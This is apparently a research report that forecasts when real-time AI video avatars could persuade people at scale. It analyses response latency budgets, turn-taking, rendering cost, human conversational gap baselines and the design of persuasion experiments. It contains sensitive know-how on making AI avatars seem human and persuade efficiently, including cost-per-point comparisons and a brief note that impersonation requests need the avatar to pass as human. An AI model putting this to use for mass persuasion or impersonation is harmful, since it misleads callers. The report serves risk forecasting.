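# Response delay, turn-taking and rendering cost as limits on persuasive real-time AI avatars

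## What an AI avatar call is and what could hold it back

A real-time AI avatar is a generated face and voice that answers a person live on a video call. The person talks into a webcam and microphone as on any other call, and software generates the avatar's words, voice and moving picture during the conversation. Its ability to respond live is new. In 2025 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, had an AI clone deliver the opening remarks of an earnings call, but, as Barrington, Bohacek and Farid point out in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), the clone was a recording and could not take the analysts' questions. Companies such as HeyGen, Tavus and Anam now sell avatars that hold a conversation.

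People worried about persuasion by such systems before anyone could buy one. In the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes called the influence of existing social media probably overblown, but thought it plausible that progress in generating text and video could make short persuasive interactions far more effective. A deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo (2026) expected synthetic performers to begin reacting to people in real time that year. Whether such calls will persuade many people, and how soon, depends partly on three possible obstacles: the avatar may answer too late, handle turn-taking badly, or cost too much to render.

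### From the last word to the first sound

Barrington and colleagues cast some of their avatars as party planners, who opened the call by asking whose birthday it was and what sort of party the caller wanted. Suppose a caller replies, "It's for my sister, she's turning forty, and she'd want something, um, small," and stops.

The word "small" first has to reach a server. The caller's computer records and compresses it, then sends it over the network in packets. The packets arrive unevenly, so the receiving end briefly buffers them to smooth the flow. Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. It can work while the caller is still talking, so most of the sentence may already be transcribed when "small" arrives.

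Now the system has to decide whether the caller has finished, which is called endpointing. The crudest method waits for a fixed stretch of silence. If the caller paused for half a second after "um", a system that waits 300 milliseconds would have cut in before "small". A system that waits 800 milliseconds would have let the caller finish, but it adds 800 milliseconds of silence before every reply, even when the caller has plainly stopped. Better methods also use the caller's wording and intonation. Some predict the end of the turn and start preparing an answer early, which wastes computation when the caller carries on. Negi, Rawat and Jain describe this approach in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers test such systems.

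A language model writes the reply, and speech synthesis turns it into a voice. Synthesis can start on the first few words while the model writes the rest, so only the time needed to produce the beginning of the reply counts toward the delay.

The next step is generating the face, and *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026), which presents open software for running avatars, shows why a fast face model is not enough for a conversation. The synthesiser delivers speech in pieces of irregular length, but the face model needs a fixed 200 milliseconds of speech to animate, plus about as much of the speech that follows, because the software encodes a sound poorly without what comes after it. The model produces five video frames at a time. The system sends each frame together with its 40-millisecond slice of the voice, which keeps the lips in step with the words but holds the voice back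 until the face is ready, so the avatar starts talking later than a voice-only assistant would.

The signal passes through compression, the network and a buffer a second time, and the caller then hears "Small" and sees the avatar's mouth open. Response latency is the time from the end of the caller's speech to that first audible or visible answer. In Kravtsov and colleagues' reference budget, the whole path takes a little under 1.8 seconds. In conversation between two people, the equivalent is the gap, the silence between the end of one speaker's turn and the start of the next.

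A developer may measure a shorter delay than the caller experiences, for example by starting the clock only when endpointing detects the end of the caller's speech, or by stopping it when the audio leaves the server. These start and stop events form the measurement boundary, and latency figures with different boundaries are not directly comparable.

The system just described is a cascaded pipeline, a chain of separate models for recognition, language, speech and face. An end-to-end model takes in and produces speech directly, and sometimes video too. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026) describes one that perceives the caller, times the reply, speaks it and draws the face. Such a model removes the hand-offs between components, though it still has to determine when to speak. Negi and colleagues caution against inferring performance from the architecture, since some cascaded systems can also listen while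 talking.

### Delay, turn-taking and rendering cost

Delay is how long the caller waits for an answer to start. Turn-taking is how speakers settle who talks when, including overlaps, interruptions and short listening signals such as "mm-hm". An avatar can easily do well on one and badly on the other. If it starts talking as soon as the caller says "um", it responds quickly but interrupts the caller. Negi and colleagues make the same point about voice agents in general. An avatar can also wait for the caller to finish every sentence but then take three seconds to reply.

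Turn-taking also requires the avatar to stop when the caller interrupts. If the avatar is listing venues and the caller breaks in with "No, wait, she hates restaurants," the voice agent, the part of the system that listens and composes the speech, may notice at once. The avatar still goes on talking, because some speech has already gone into the face model and the video buffer. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026), an account of the video company Runway's avatar service, reports that three to five chunks of speech, each a sixth of a second long, are in the pipeline at any moment. The language model may also have written eight venues when the caller heard only two. The AVTR-1 software reports how much speech it let through, so that the voice agent can delete the unheard part from its record of the conversation.

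An avatar also needs to react visibly while it listens. If it sits frozen while the caller talks for twenty seconds, it may seem like a paused video even if it then replies with perfect timing. A system that can listen while speaking or showing reactions is called full duplex.

Rendering cost is the cost per minute of generating the avatar's moving face. A text chatbot's operator can run many users' requests through one chip together, but an avatar's frames must be drawn on time for each caller. Runway's service must finish four new frames every 166.7 milliseconds, and one call fills four of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The operator also pays for rendering while the caller is speaking, because the listening face must be drawn too. The lighter AVTR-1 model predicts only 42 numbers per frame, for head rotation and facial expression, and a renderer then bends a still portrait to match. This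 process can run on some consumer graphics cards. How much callers would miss the heavier model's picture is a separate question.

A faster face model can lower cost without shortening delay. When Runway's engineers sped up the main video computation, response latency stayed the same because the system was already waiting for the next slice of speech to arrive, and finishing sooner only made it wait longer. The speed-up did let the service run with more headroom on the same chips. A forecast that assumed falling chip costs would bring quicker answers would have been wrong here.

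### Gate, handicap or passed limit

Each of these limits may or may not be a gating factor, meaning a condition without which the outcome does not happen. In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, a textbook on testing for such conditions, Dul (2026) puts the logic as "If not X, then not Y" and stresses that no other factor can compensate for the missing one. For example, a video call needs a working network connection, however charming the avatar is.

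Most influences are not necessary conditions. *Summary of NCA*, from the Erasmus research institute (ERIM) in Rotterdam, contrasts necessity with the additive logic of ordinary statistical models, in which a higher value of one factor can make up for a low value of another. A handicap follows this additive logic, so it lowers the effect in proportion to its size, and strength elsewhere can offset it.

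As a hypothetical example, suppose an avatar with no delay would move its callers' opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale.

| If delay is... | Avatar answering in 3 seconds | Avatar answering in 1 second | Effect of better arguments on the 3-second avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| a gate at 2 seconds | 0 points | 8 points | none |
| a handicap of 1 point per second | 5 points | 7 points | can win back the lost 3 points |
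| a limit already passed at 4 seconds | 8 points | 8 points | adds to the full 8 |

The last row is a gate, or necessary condition, that is already met. A short delay could be strictly necessary, in the sense that nobody would sit through a ten-second wait, and still be irrelevant to the forecast if every avatar on sale responds well within the limit. Dul's treatment allows for this by tying a required level of the condition to a given level of the outcome, so the claim that delay is a gate is incomplete without stating how much delay and how much persuasion.

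Testing for a gate also takes different evidence from testing for a handicap. If slow avatars persuade less on average, that fits either a handicap or a gate that some of the slow avatars failed to get through. An avatar that persuaded people despite being on the wrong side of the threshold counts against a gate, because a gate would make that impossible. Dul allows for measurement errors and the occasional exception, but a body of such cases means there is no gate, at least at that level.

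A factor can also block one outcome without affecting another. For example, rendering cost might well prevent a million calls, but it does not stop one expensive avatar from changing someone's mind.

### Persuasive effect and pass rate

A persuasive effect is the average difference in attitude or behaviour between people randomly assigned to a persuasive conversation and people randomly assigned to a control group. In an invented experiment, 200 people rate their agreement with "The city should build a tram line" from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to talk for ten minutes with an avatar that argues for the tram, and the other 100 to talk for ten minutes with the same avatar about films. Everyone then rates the statement again. The tram group averages 58 and the film group averages 51, so the persuasive effect is 7 points.

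The tram group rose by 8 points, but only 7 of those can be credited to the avatar's arguments. The film group rose by a point without anyone trying to persuade it, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time. Assigning people to conversations at random matters just as much as having this comparison group. If people had picked their own conversation, tram enthusiasts might have picked the one about the tram, and their existing enthusiasm would have been mistaken for an effect of the avatar.

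*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design for typed conversations with no face or voice, with a chat on a neutral topic as the control. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) likewise compared average opinion after the conversation with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The outcome can also be an action, such as giving money.

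To measure the effect of delay, the experiment needs a third group, which hears the same tram arguments from a slower avatar. If this group's average rating is 56, the slower avatar's persuasive effect is 5 points, 2 fewer than the faster avatar's. A difference that small is hard to detect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, then with 100 people per group even the faster avatar's 7-point effect has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 14. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point loss, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group, or about 880 if they adjust for first ratings that correlate at 0.8 with the second. A small experiment that finds no difference between fast and slow avatars therefore does not show that delay is harmless.

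Seeming human is a different outcome, measured by the pass rate, which is the share of judgements in which judges take a machine for a human. If 30 of 100 listeners say "human", the pass rate is 0.30. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played people recorded conversations and asked whether the second speaker was a person or a machine. They call the pass rate the success rate and set the threshold at 0.5, the rate expected from guessing. A pass rate means little unless the same judges also rate real people, since suspicious judges will also mistake more real people for machines. It also depends on which clues the test leaves in. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses in their recordings, which is reasonable for a study of speech, but it means their pass rate cannot show the effect of delay.

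Barrington and colleagues list both realism and persuasive capacity as sources of risk, and an avatar can have either without the other. A caller might spot the avatar within seconds and still change their mind about a tram because the figures on fares were new to them. Another might take the avatar for a real person but be too bored to be persuaded. How much the pass rate matters probably depends on what the avatar is asking for. If the request depends on who is speaking, as when a caller believes a relative needs money, the avatar almost has to pass as human, because the request fails once the caller recognises the machine. An argument about trams depends on its content, so being recognised might weaken it, make no difference, or conceivably help, if people think a machine has no stake in the tram. Finding out which takes a persuasion experiment, because a pass rate doesn't measure whether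 callers changed their minds.

### The forecasting question

One earlier attempt to define an AI avatar call is *Will I have a convincing video call*, a question on Manifold, a prediction market where users bet on future events. It asked whether its creator would, before July 2025, have a video call of more than five minutes with a fully synthetic character, at 720p resolution or better, with decent lip sync and a delay "roughly comparable to human conversation". The market resolved to NO. The length and resolution conditions are good because anyone can check them. The delay condition depends on one person's judgment, and the question doesn't define where the delay starts and ends. The question also doesn't cover price or persuasion.

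A forecaster of persuasion needs to estimate when real-time avatar calls will be cheap enough to hold with very large numbers of people, and natural enough to have a persuasive effect that a randomised experiment can confirm. The forecaster also needs to know which of delay, turn-taking and rendering cost, if any, determines that date.

A million ten-minute calls total ten million minutes, so each extra cent per minute adds $100,000. Whether a cheaper, slower avatar is the better buy depends on how delay limits persuasion. If the fast avatar in the invented tram experiment costs 20 cents a minute and the slow one 10, a ten-minute call with the fast avatar costs $2.00 for 7 points of persuasion, or about 29 cents a point. The same call with the slow avatar costs $1.00 for 5 points, or 20 cents a point. If delay is a handicap that only reduces persuasion, a campaign with a fixed budget buys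 the slow avatar, and persuasive avatar calls at scale arrive sooner than a forecaster who assumes they need human-like timing would expect. If delay is a gate that the slow avatar fails to clear, the slow avatar has no effect at any price.

The forecaster first measures how long people take to answer one another, which gives a baseline for judging whether an avatar is slow. The next step is to measure the avatars' delays against that baseline and check whether they start, stop and listen at the right moments. The forecaster then estimates the effects on callers, using separate experiments for the pass rate and the persuasive effect, followed by the cost per minute and finally the date. A later finding can make an earlier one unimportant. For example, if delay turns out to barely change the persuasive effect, the forecaster can stop extrapolating latency and track the price instead.

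## Set the human baseline: how fast people answer and what a late answer signals

A forecaster needs to know how fast people answer before calling an avatar slow. The usual figure is an average of 200 milliseconds, which fairly summarizes much of the research on conversation. That average varies with the language, the question, the point from which researchers measure the delay, and whether the two people are in the same room. It is probably wrong for video calls.

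### The rules that keep gaps short

The standard account of turn-taking in conversation analysis, the detailed study of recorded everyday talk, comes from a 1974 paper by Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) restates that account and tests it against newer data. People build a turn out of units, which can be as short as one word ("Tomorrow?") or as long as a sentence. The speaker may change wherever a unit could count as finished. If the current speaker has chosen who goes next, for example by asking that person a question, the speaker has to stop and the chosen person has to start. Otherwise, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on. The same rules apply at the end of the next unit.

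A delay after a question matters more than a delay after a remark. If Ana tells Ben, "I've booked the hall," Ben may speak but doesn't, so Ana adds, "The one by the river." Because Ana had to give Ben the first chance to speak, pauses within one person's talk should be longer than gaps between speakers, and they are, by about 140 milliseconds on average. If Ana instead asks, "Did you book the hall?", Ben owes an answer, and both of them will hear a silence as Ben not answering. An avatar that takes callers' questions will often be in Ben's position.

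The rules also keep overlaps short. Levinson and Torreira analysed 348 American telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk, and found that one person was speaking 77% of the time, nobody was speaking 19% of the time, and both were speaking less than 4% of the time. Overlaps occurred at 30% of speaker changes, with a median length of about a fifth of a second. In a sample of 200 overlaps, nearly three quarters involved a listening signal or a brief agreement such as "yeah", which people don't treat as an attempt to take over.

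Researchers usually measure gaps and overlaps on one scale, so a reply that starts 100 milliseconds before the question ends counts as −100. An average near zero means that early and late starts cancel out, not that people start exactly on time.

### Ten languages and one kind of question

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known comparison of response times across languages. It uses video recordings of informal conversation in ten languages, some of them small and unwritten, to measure the time from the end of each yes/no question to the start of the response. Nods and audible breaths before speaking counted as responses.

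The overview *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports a mean response time of 208 milliseconds across ten languages. Japanese speakers were fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers slowest, at 469. The others were Tzeltal, a Mayan language (67), Yélî Dnye, from Papua New Guinea (71), Dutch (108), Korean (182), English (236), Italian (309), Lao (419) and ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom, from Namibia (423). Every language's average was within roughly a quarter of a second of the overall mean, and Stivers and colleagues concluded that people everywhere use the same system at slightly different speeds. Signers seem to use it too, since *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* puts the most common gap in sign language at 200 milliseconds.

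The 200-millisecond figure for how fast people answer is a mean, and the same study's median and most common value are smaller. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets*, a blog post by a linguist who repeated the measurement on a much larger set of phone calls, quotes the study's medians. Across all ten languages, the median was 100 milliseconds and the most common value was 0. For English, the median was also 0, but the mean was 236 milliseconds because a minority of slow answers pulled it up.

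What people were saying also affected the gap in every language. Confirming answers came faster than disconfirming ones, nods faster than words, and real answers faster than replies that did not answer the question. People also responded sooner when the questioner was looking at them. *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) notes that in one sample of 219 questions from the study, the average gap was about 75 milliseconds for answers such as "yeah" and about 400 for answers such as "no", which is double the textbook gap.

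Other measurements widen the range further. Levinson and Torreira list English averages of 236 milliseconds from the ten-language study and 410 to 480 from two older ones, which used different methods and covered other kinds of talk. The review *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer comparison of 24 languages that found an average of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, answers to questions took 0.75 seconds on average and about half of all silences in the recordings lasted more than 0.9 seconds. Nothing suggests that Garrwa speakers find their own conversations stilted. Timing also varies within a language. In the American phone calls behind the Language Log post, the median was 30 milliseconds when two women talked and 130 when two men did.

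When people switch conversation partners, their response gaps also drift toward the new partner's, according to work that Levinson and Torreira review. A caller might therefore slow down to match a slow avatar, which would skew a human baseline measured from the caller's gaps in that conversation.

### Planning the answer before the question ends

A gap of 200 milliseconds is too short to think of an answer. In laboratory studies, people take about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture. Levinson and Torreira use a review of many such experiments to divide that time into 175 milliseconds to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, 80 to retrieve its sounds, 125 to arrange them into syllables and 145 to prepare the movements of the mouth. People take 740 to 800 milliseconds to start naming two things, and about a second and a half to start describing a simple scene in a sentence, such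 as a boy kicking a ball.

People must therefore plan their reply while the other person is still talking, which requires predicting what that person will say. Bögels and colleagues tested this with a quiz, which Levinson and Torreira describe. Some questions made the answer clear early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and others only at the end ("Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?"). The contestants' brain activity showed the signature of speech production within half a second of the point where the answer became available, so with the early questions, planning could be under way a second or more before the question ended.

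A speaker who has an answer ready still has to start it at the right moment. In another experiment, listeners pressed a button when they thought a recorded question was about to finish. If the question ended with the normal stretching and pitch movement of a final syllable, they pressed about 100 milliseconds after the end. If the researchers cut a longer question short, so that the words made a complete sentence but the melody did not sound final, listeners pressed about 400 milliseconds after the end, apparently because they had waited to hear silence.

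Heldner and Edlund doubted that prediction was needed, because 41 to 45% of the intervals between speakers in their recordings were longer than 200 milliseconds. They thought this was long enough for the next speaker simply to have reacted to the silence. Levinson and Torreira reply that reacting takes longer. A "t" or "p" can contain a silence of up to 180 milliseconds, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to be sure that a silence isn't part of a consonant. Choosing between two answers that are already prepared takes another 350. A person who waited for silence would therefore start speaking after about 550 milliseconds, yet 70 to 82% of changes of speaker happen within 500. Levinson and Torreira accept that a minority of slower answers could be reactions to silence.

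The simplest endpointing methods wait for silence to decide that a speaker has finished. An avatar that uses one cannot match the usual human gap, however fast its other parts run. A person who waited for silence could not match it either.

### What a late answer suggests

Conversation analysts have long held that people delay saying no, so a silence after an invitation suggests a refusal is coming. Kendrick and Torreira tested this on 195 replies to invitations, offers, requests, suggestions and proposals in real telephone calls. Of these, 123 were acceptances and 72 were refusals. The most common gap before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both acceptances and refusals.

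Acceptances and refusals differed in timing only at long gaps. A quarter of the refusals began after more than 700 milliseconds, compared with 9% of the acceptances. That is 18 refusals and 11 acceptances, so about 62% of replies this late were refusals, compared with 37% of all replies. A long silence is some evidence of a refusal, but more than a third of these late replies were acceptances.

Kendrick and Torreira found that the timing of a reply was more closely related to its wording than to whether it was a yes or a no. Long gaps usually came before hedged replies, such as an acceptance that depends on someone else's plans or a refusal softened with "well" and "I don't think", rather than a simple yes or a flat no. Between 150 and 300 milliseconds, 76% of replies were plain. The share fell to 42% just past 300 milliseconds and to 15% past 600. Unqualified acceptances were most common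 at around 275 milliseconds and qualified ones at around 500. Flat refusals were the quickest, typically starting just before the other person had finished.

The same study shows that the measured delay depends on which sound counts as the start of the reply. In one call, a woman called Bea turns down an invitation to come over for coffee. The first sound of her reply, a breath followed by "Well", comes after 151 milliseconds, and the first word of substance comes after 767 milliseconds. Both measurements are accurate. An avatar can also produce a quick "hmm" long before its answer is ready, so any measurement of its delay has to specify which sound ends the wait.

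Kendrick and Torreira observed real conversations, so their figures describe what long gaps go with, not how listeners interpret them. Most of the experiments on interpretation ask people to listen to a recording of others and rate them. In a 2006 experiment that Kendrick and Torreira summarise, Roberts, Francis and Morgan played simulated phone calls in which one person asked a favour and the other said yes after 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. The longer the gap, the less willing listeners rated the person who agreed.

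Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011), in *Judgments Concerning the Valence of Inter-Turn Silence*, repeated the test with speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese in their home countries. They used the same three gaps and added conversations in which one person agreed with the other's opinion. All three groups took longer gaps as a bad sign and gave them lower ratings, but they scored the same silence differently because they differed in how much agreement they expected to begin with. Japanese listeners did not differ greatly from the others, even though Japanese speakers had the shortest gaps in the ten-language study.

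Testing only three gap lengths cannot show how long a pause must be before the speaker starts to seem less willing. Roberts and Francis (2013) looked for that point with American English speakers, and Kohtz and Niebuhr (2017), in *How Long is Too Long?*, replicated their result with 28 German listeners. Speakers seemed less willing as the pause grew, particularly once it passed what the researchers call a tolerance threshold of 600 milliseconds. The threshold is approximate, because ratings also changed with the speaking rate around the pause and with what filled it, whether silence, breathing or café noise. It is close to the 550 milliseconds a person would need to react to silence alone. Listeners may take anything slower as a sign that the speaker had no ready answer, but this is a guess.

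*Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest evidence on how gaps between turns feel to the people talking. Sixty-six students, mostly strangers to one another, held 322 ten-minute conversations in pairs. After each conversation, they rated how much they had enjoyed it, then watched the video and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment. When the average gap was one standard deviation longer, enjoyment was about a third of a standard deviation lower. The partner's speed mattered more than the participant's own, and only the partner's clearly predicted how connected the participant felt. If this carries over to avatars, callers will mind the avatar's delays more than their own.

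These ratings cannot show that the gaps caused the feeling, since people who get on well probably also answer faster. So Templeton and colleagues took six clips of about 23 seconds from the recordings and changed only the gaps. The gaps averaged 279 milliseconds in the original clips, 56 in a fast version and 557 in a slow version. Each of 450 online listeners heard one version of every clip. Listeners thought the speakers enjoyed themselves more and felt more connected in the fast version than in the original. They rated the slow version below the original on enjoyment, but the difference on connection was not statistically significant. A second sample gave the same results.

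This is good evidence that gaps alone can change an impression, but it comes from people who only listened to the conversations. Even the slow version kept gaps under 600 milliseconds, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at one or two seconds. The conversations were also friendly small talk among students, while persuasion is often more like an argument. Templeton and colleagues expect that timing could work differently in a negotiation or an argument, where a very quick reply may signal that the other person isn't listening.

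How awkward a silence feels also depends on the speakers' relationship, as the title of *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* states. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, people whom observers judged to be better listeners also answered strangers faster. Most avatars will be strangers to their callers, so their late answers are more likely to seem awkward than a friend's would.

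### People answer more slowly on video

Julie Boland, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and three undergraduates ran two experiments to see whether Zoom changes the timing of conversation. Boland described them in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), in an account that PsyPost also carried. In one, people answered recorded yes/no questions played either from their own computer or over Zoom. They took an average of 297 milliseconds to respond to their own computer and 976 over Zoom, according to Marginal Revolution's *How to talk on Zoom* (2023). The questions were recordings in both conditions, so the 297 is not a face-to-face figure, although the blog post could give that impression. In the other experiment, the same pairs of friends talked freely in person and over Zoom. The gap between speakers averaged 135 milliseconds in person and 487 over Zoom, where people also spoke for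 longer at a time and changed speakers less often.

Transmission lag explains only part of the extra 352 milliseconds. The University of Michigan's *Zoom disrupts the rhythm of conversation* reports a lag of about 30 to 70 milliseconds, well under the 150 that Zoom describes as unnoticeable on its support pages. Even counted once in each direction, the lag accounts for at most 140 milliseconds, so people must have added the rest.

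Boland proposes that brain rhythms normally synchronize with the other speaker's syllables and help time the reply. On this account, even a small, variable lag breaks the synchronization, and people fall back on slower, more deliberate methods. The idea remains unproven. Levinson and Torreira accept that a low-level rhythm may help with timing but argue that it cannot govern turn-taking by itself, because turns vary too much in length. They also report that people change speakers faster on the telephone than in person. If so, the slower replies on video calls come from something particular to video, not from people being apart and unable to see each other.

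Xia, in *Temporal Aspects of Turn-Taking in Zoom Conversations* (2023), found a smaller slowdown in Berlin. Twenty German speakers who knew each other well worked in pairs to find the differences between two similar pictures, either in the same room or over Zoom from separate rooms of the same building. The median gap was 270 milliseconds in person and 437 on Zoom. They switched speakers about 18 times a minute in person and 15 times on Zoom, where they also spoke slightly more slowly and overlapped for longer, probably because each person learned late that the other had started. Xia concludes that the 200-millisecond rule does not describe Zoom and suggests an upper limit for common gaps of 450 milliseconds there, compared with 300 in person. Xia removed the longest gaps, about 7% of the total, which lowered the averages.

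In person, the German pairs answered more slowly than the friends in Boland's study, perhaps because the picture task takes concentration. On Zoom, the two groups had similar average gaps of 487 and 477 milliseconds. That agreement is reassuring, but both groups were small and made up of people who already knew each other. A forecaster could compute a firmer number from CANDOR, a public collection of more than 1,600 one-to-one Zoom conversations.

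A recording can also understate how long someone on a call waits for an answer. The wait includes the time the question takes to reach the other person, the time that person takes to answer, and the time the answer takes to travel back. Xia recorded each speaker with a separate microphone and merged the tracks. If the merged tracks share one clock, the measured gap includes the question's travel time but not the answer's.

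The effect is easy to see when the lag is large. Seuren, Wherton and colleagues (2021), in *Whose turn is it anyway?*, compared recordings from both ends of 25 video consultations between British patients and clinicians. In one consultation, with a lag of about 750 milliseconds each way, a nurse asked a patient about his medication. He answered almost at once, but on her recording his answer came 1.5 seconds late. After 1.2 seconds of silence, she had repeated the question just before his answer reached her.

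### Who gets the blame for a delay

The nurse could not have known that the line was slow and did not act as if it was. Seuren and colleagues collected 130 silences caused only by the lag. In 33 of them no answer was due, and the speaker carried on, talking over the other person, who had already begun. When an answer was due, the speaker nearly always treated the silence as a missing answer and repeated the question, reworded it or added a prompt. In the three exceptions the speaker blamed the technology, but not the delay. From their material they judge that a lag of around 100 milliseconds barely disturbs turn-taking, while people routinely struggle at 700. These lags are one-way, so the person waiting for an answer hears about 200 milliseconds of extra silence at the shorter lag and 1.4 seconds at the longer one. The calls date from 2015 to 2018, many of the patients were old and new to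 video, and Seuren and colleagues acknowledge that people have since become more aware of lag.

When people do not notice that a phone line is delayed, they may attribute slow replies to the other person's character. Schoenenberg and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Why are you so slow?* by controlling the delay in telephone conversations. One experiment had three people on the line, and another had pairs of strangers who rated each other's personality after the call. Delays of up to 1.2 seconds had no measurable effect on how people rated the quality of the connection, but with long delays people thought their partner less attentive, less extraverted and less conscientious.

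Schoenenberg and colleagues had expected ratings of the connection to fall a little, and their review of earlier work suggests why the effect was so weak. An echo reveals a delay, and people who hear one rate the line much lower. People who know each other well can also tell that something is wrong with the connection, because they know how fast the other person usually answers, and a prize for speed makes them more critical. Strangers in an ordinary conversation have none of these clues, so they think the other person is slow.

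These participants were in the conversation and believed, correctly, that they were talking to a human. Their delay also differed from an avatar's, because a slow line makes both people wait and talk over each other, while an avatar that computes slowly keeps only the caller waiting. Researchers have also delayed AI agents on purpose, but those experiments belong with the question of how human the avatar seems. Schoenenberg and colleagues show that a caller's satisfaction with a call is a poor way to detect harm from delay. A company could survey callers, find that they rate a slow avatar's connection as fine, and miss that they had come to think less of the avatar.

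Long delays may not always hurt communication. Stacie Renfro Powers and colleagues got mixed results when they put a one-second delay into video conversations, in a study that Jeff Grabmeier wrote up for Ohio State University. Powers warned that in some situations a delay "could cause people to really misunderstand each other". The data date from 2004, when few people had made a video call. In *The Fragility of Intergroup Relations* (2008), a related study by Pearson, West and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, White, Black and Latino participants talked with someone of their own or another group. Delay made people more anxious when their partner came from a different group, but its effects within groups were different.

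Delay also affects task performance unevenly. Krausman (2019) had 30 pairs play intelligence analysts and solve a fictitious terror plot over an audio or video link with a delay of 0, 800 or 1,600 milliseconds. Pairs took longer at 800 milliseconds, and at 1,600 they shared less information and felt more frustrated, but they still solved the plot as accurately as the pairs with no delay.

*Video increases the perception of naturalness during remote interactions with latency* reports that, in an experiment with delayed sound and picture, delay had a weaker effect when people could see each other than when they could only hear each other. Avatars may therefore have a slight advantage over voice-only agents.

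These findings suggest that delays of up to about a second don't prevent conversation. The patients and nurses always resumed taking turns, in one case after nearly 13 seconds of both stopping and both starting again. Krausman's pairs still got the right answer. Adults also talk happily with five-year-olds, who still take around a second to respond. Delay acted as a handicap in these studies, and its size depended on the relationship, the task and each side's expectations. None of the studies measured whether anyone changed their mind.

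### Choosing a baseline

| Speakers | Setting | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten languages (Stivers and colleagues) | In person, answers to yes/no questions | mean 208 ms, median 100 ms |
| Pairs of friends (Boland) | In person, free conversation | mean 135 ms |
| The same pairs | Zoom | mean 487 ms |
| German pairs (Xia) | In person, picture task | mean 348 ms, median 270 ms |
| The same pairs | Zoom | mean 477 ms, median 437 ms |

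There is a serious argument for using face-to-face conversation as the baseline. People learn to take turns in person, and the patients and nurses carried those habits into the call without noticing that the medium had changed. A caller who hears 1.5 seconds of silence after a question interprets it as they would in person. If shorter gaps make people feel more connected all the way down to 56 milliseconds, as the eavesdroppers' ratings suggest, an avatar might benefit from responding faster than an ordinary video caller.

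For most forecasting questions, though, the video-call baseline is better. An avatar call competes with other video calls, where people also answer slowly. Someone who has used Zoom for years has heard thousands of half-second gaps from other people, so a gap of that length is only weak evidence that the speaker isn't human. The video baseline is also the right comparison for judging whether an avatar could replace a human campaigner on a video link, because the campaigner would face the same delays. But the evidence for this baseline is thin, and the baseline itself changes. Better connections would shorten human gaps on video, and avatars would then have to answer faster to match them.

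The choice between the face-to-face and Zoom baselines matters more for an avatar that answers in 600 milliseconds than for AVTR-1. AVTR-1's budget of a little under 1.8 seconds is about nine times the face-to-face gap and not quite four times the Zoom gap, so the avatar is late by either standard and past the point where listeners begin to hear reluctance. An avatar that answers in 600 milliseconds takes three times as long as a person across the table but only about a tenth of a second longer than a person on Zoom, so the baseline determines whether it counts as late. A forecaster who expects avatars to reach 600 milliseconds soon but uses the 200-millisecond face-to-face baseline will predict a later date for natural-seeming calls, because they will be waiting for an improvement that callers may hardly notice.

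Even with the right medium, a single threshold would mislead, because human response times vary and the variation carries information. People say yes quickly and take longer to hedge. An avatar that answered every question after exactly 200 milliseconds would match the human average but not human timing, and it might seem glib when the question was painful. Eavesdroppers' ratings also fall gradually with delay rather than starting to drop at 200 milliseconds, and they fall more steeply after about 600.

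The forecaster should write the baseline as a range and specify the medium, the kind of reply and the measurement boundary. For an ordinary answer on a video call, people typically respond in roughly 400 to 500 milliseconds, and listeners start to read meaning into a pause at 600 to 700 milliseconds. Both ranges should be slightly higher if the source recorded only one end of the call, and they should also be higher for difficult questions, which people take longer to answer.

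## Measure how long the avatar takes to answer

People on video calls typically answer in 400 to 500 milliseconds, while an avatar that uses AVTR-1 for its face needs almost 1.8 seconds. The avatar's figure is the sum of the steps between the caller's last word and the avatar's first:

response latency = network in + endpointing + recognition + first language token + first audio + first frame + network out

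The language model's part of the delay ends when it produces its first token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. The speech synthesiser's part ends with its first sound, and the face model's part ends with its first picture.

### The sum for one cascaded avatar

Kravtsov and colleagues calculated this sum for a call in which a commercial voice agent supplies the speech and AVTR-1 supplies the face. They measured the face's delay over ten exchanges and took the other delays from the June 2026 revision of *Voice AI & Voice Agents* (2025), a guide by maintainers of Pipecat, an open-source framework for building voice agents.

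| Term | Milliseconds | Can it overlap with another step? |
|---|---|---|
| Network in, with microphone, compression and buffering | 114 | Not for the caller's last word |
| Endpointing and recognition | 300 | Recognition mostly can, but waiting for silence cannot |
| First language token | 650 | Only if the model starts before the caller finishes |
| First audio | 140 | No, though the rest of the speech can |
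| First frame | 454 | No, though later frames can |
| Network out, with compression, buffering and speaker | 89 | No |
| Links between the avatar's server and the voice agent | 10 | No |
| Total | 1,757 | |

Transmission takes only 24 of the 203 milliseconds in the two network rows. The caller's device, compression and buffers take the rest.

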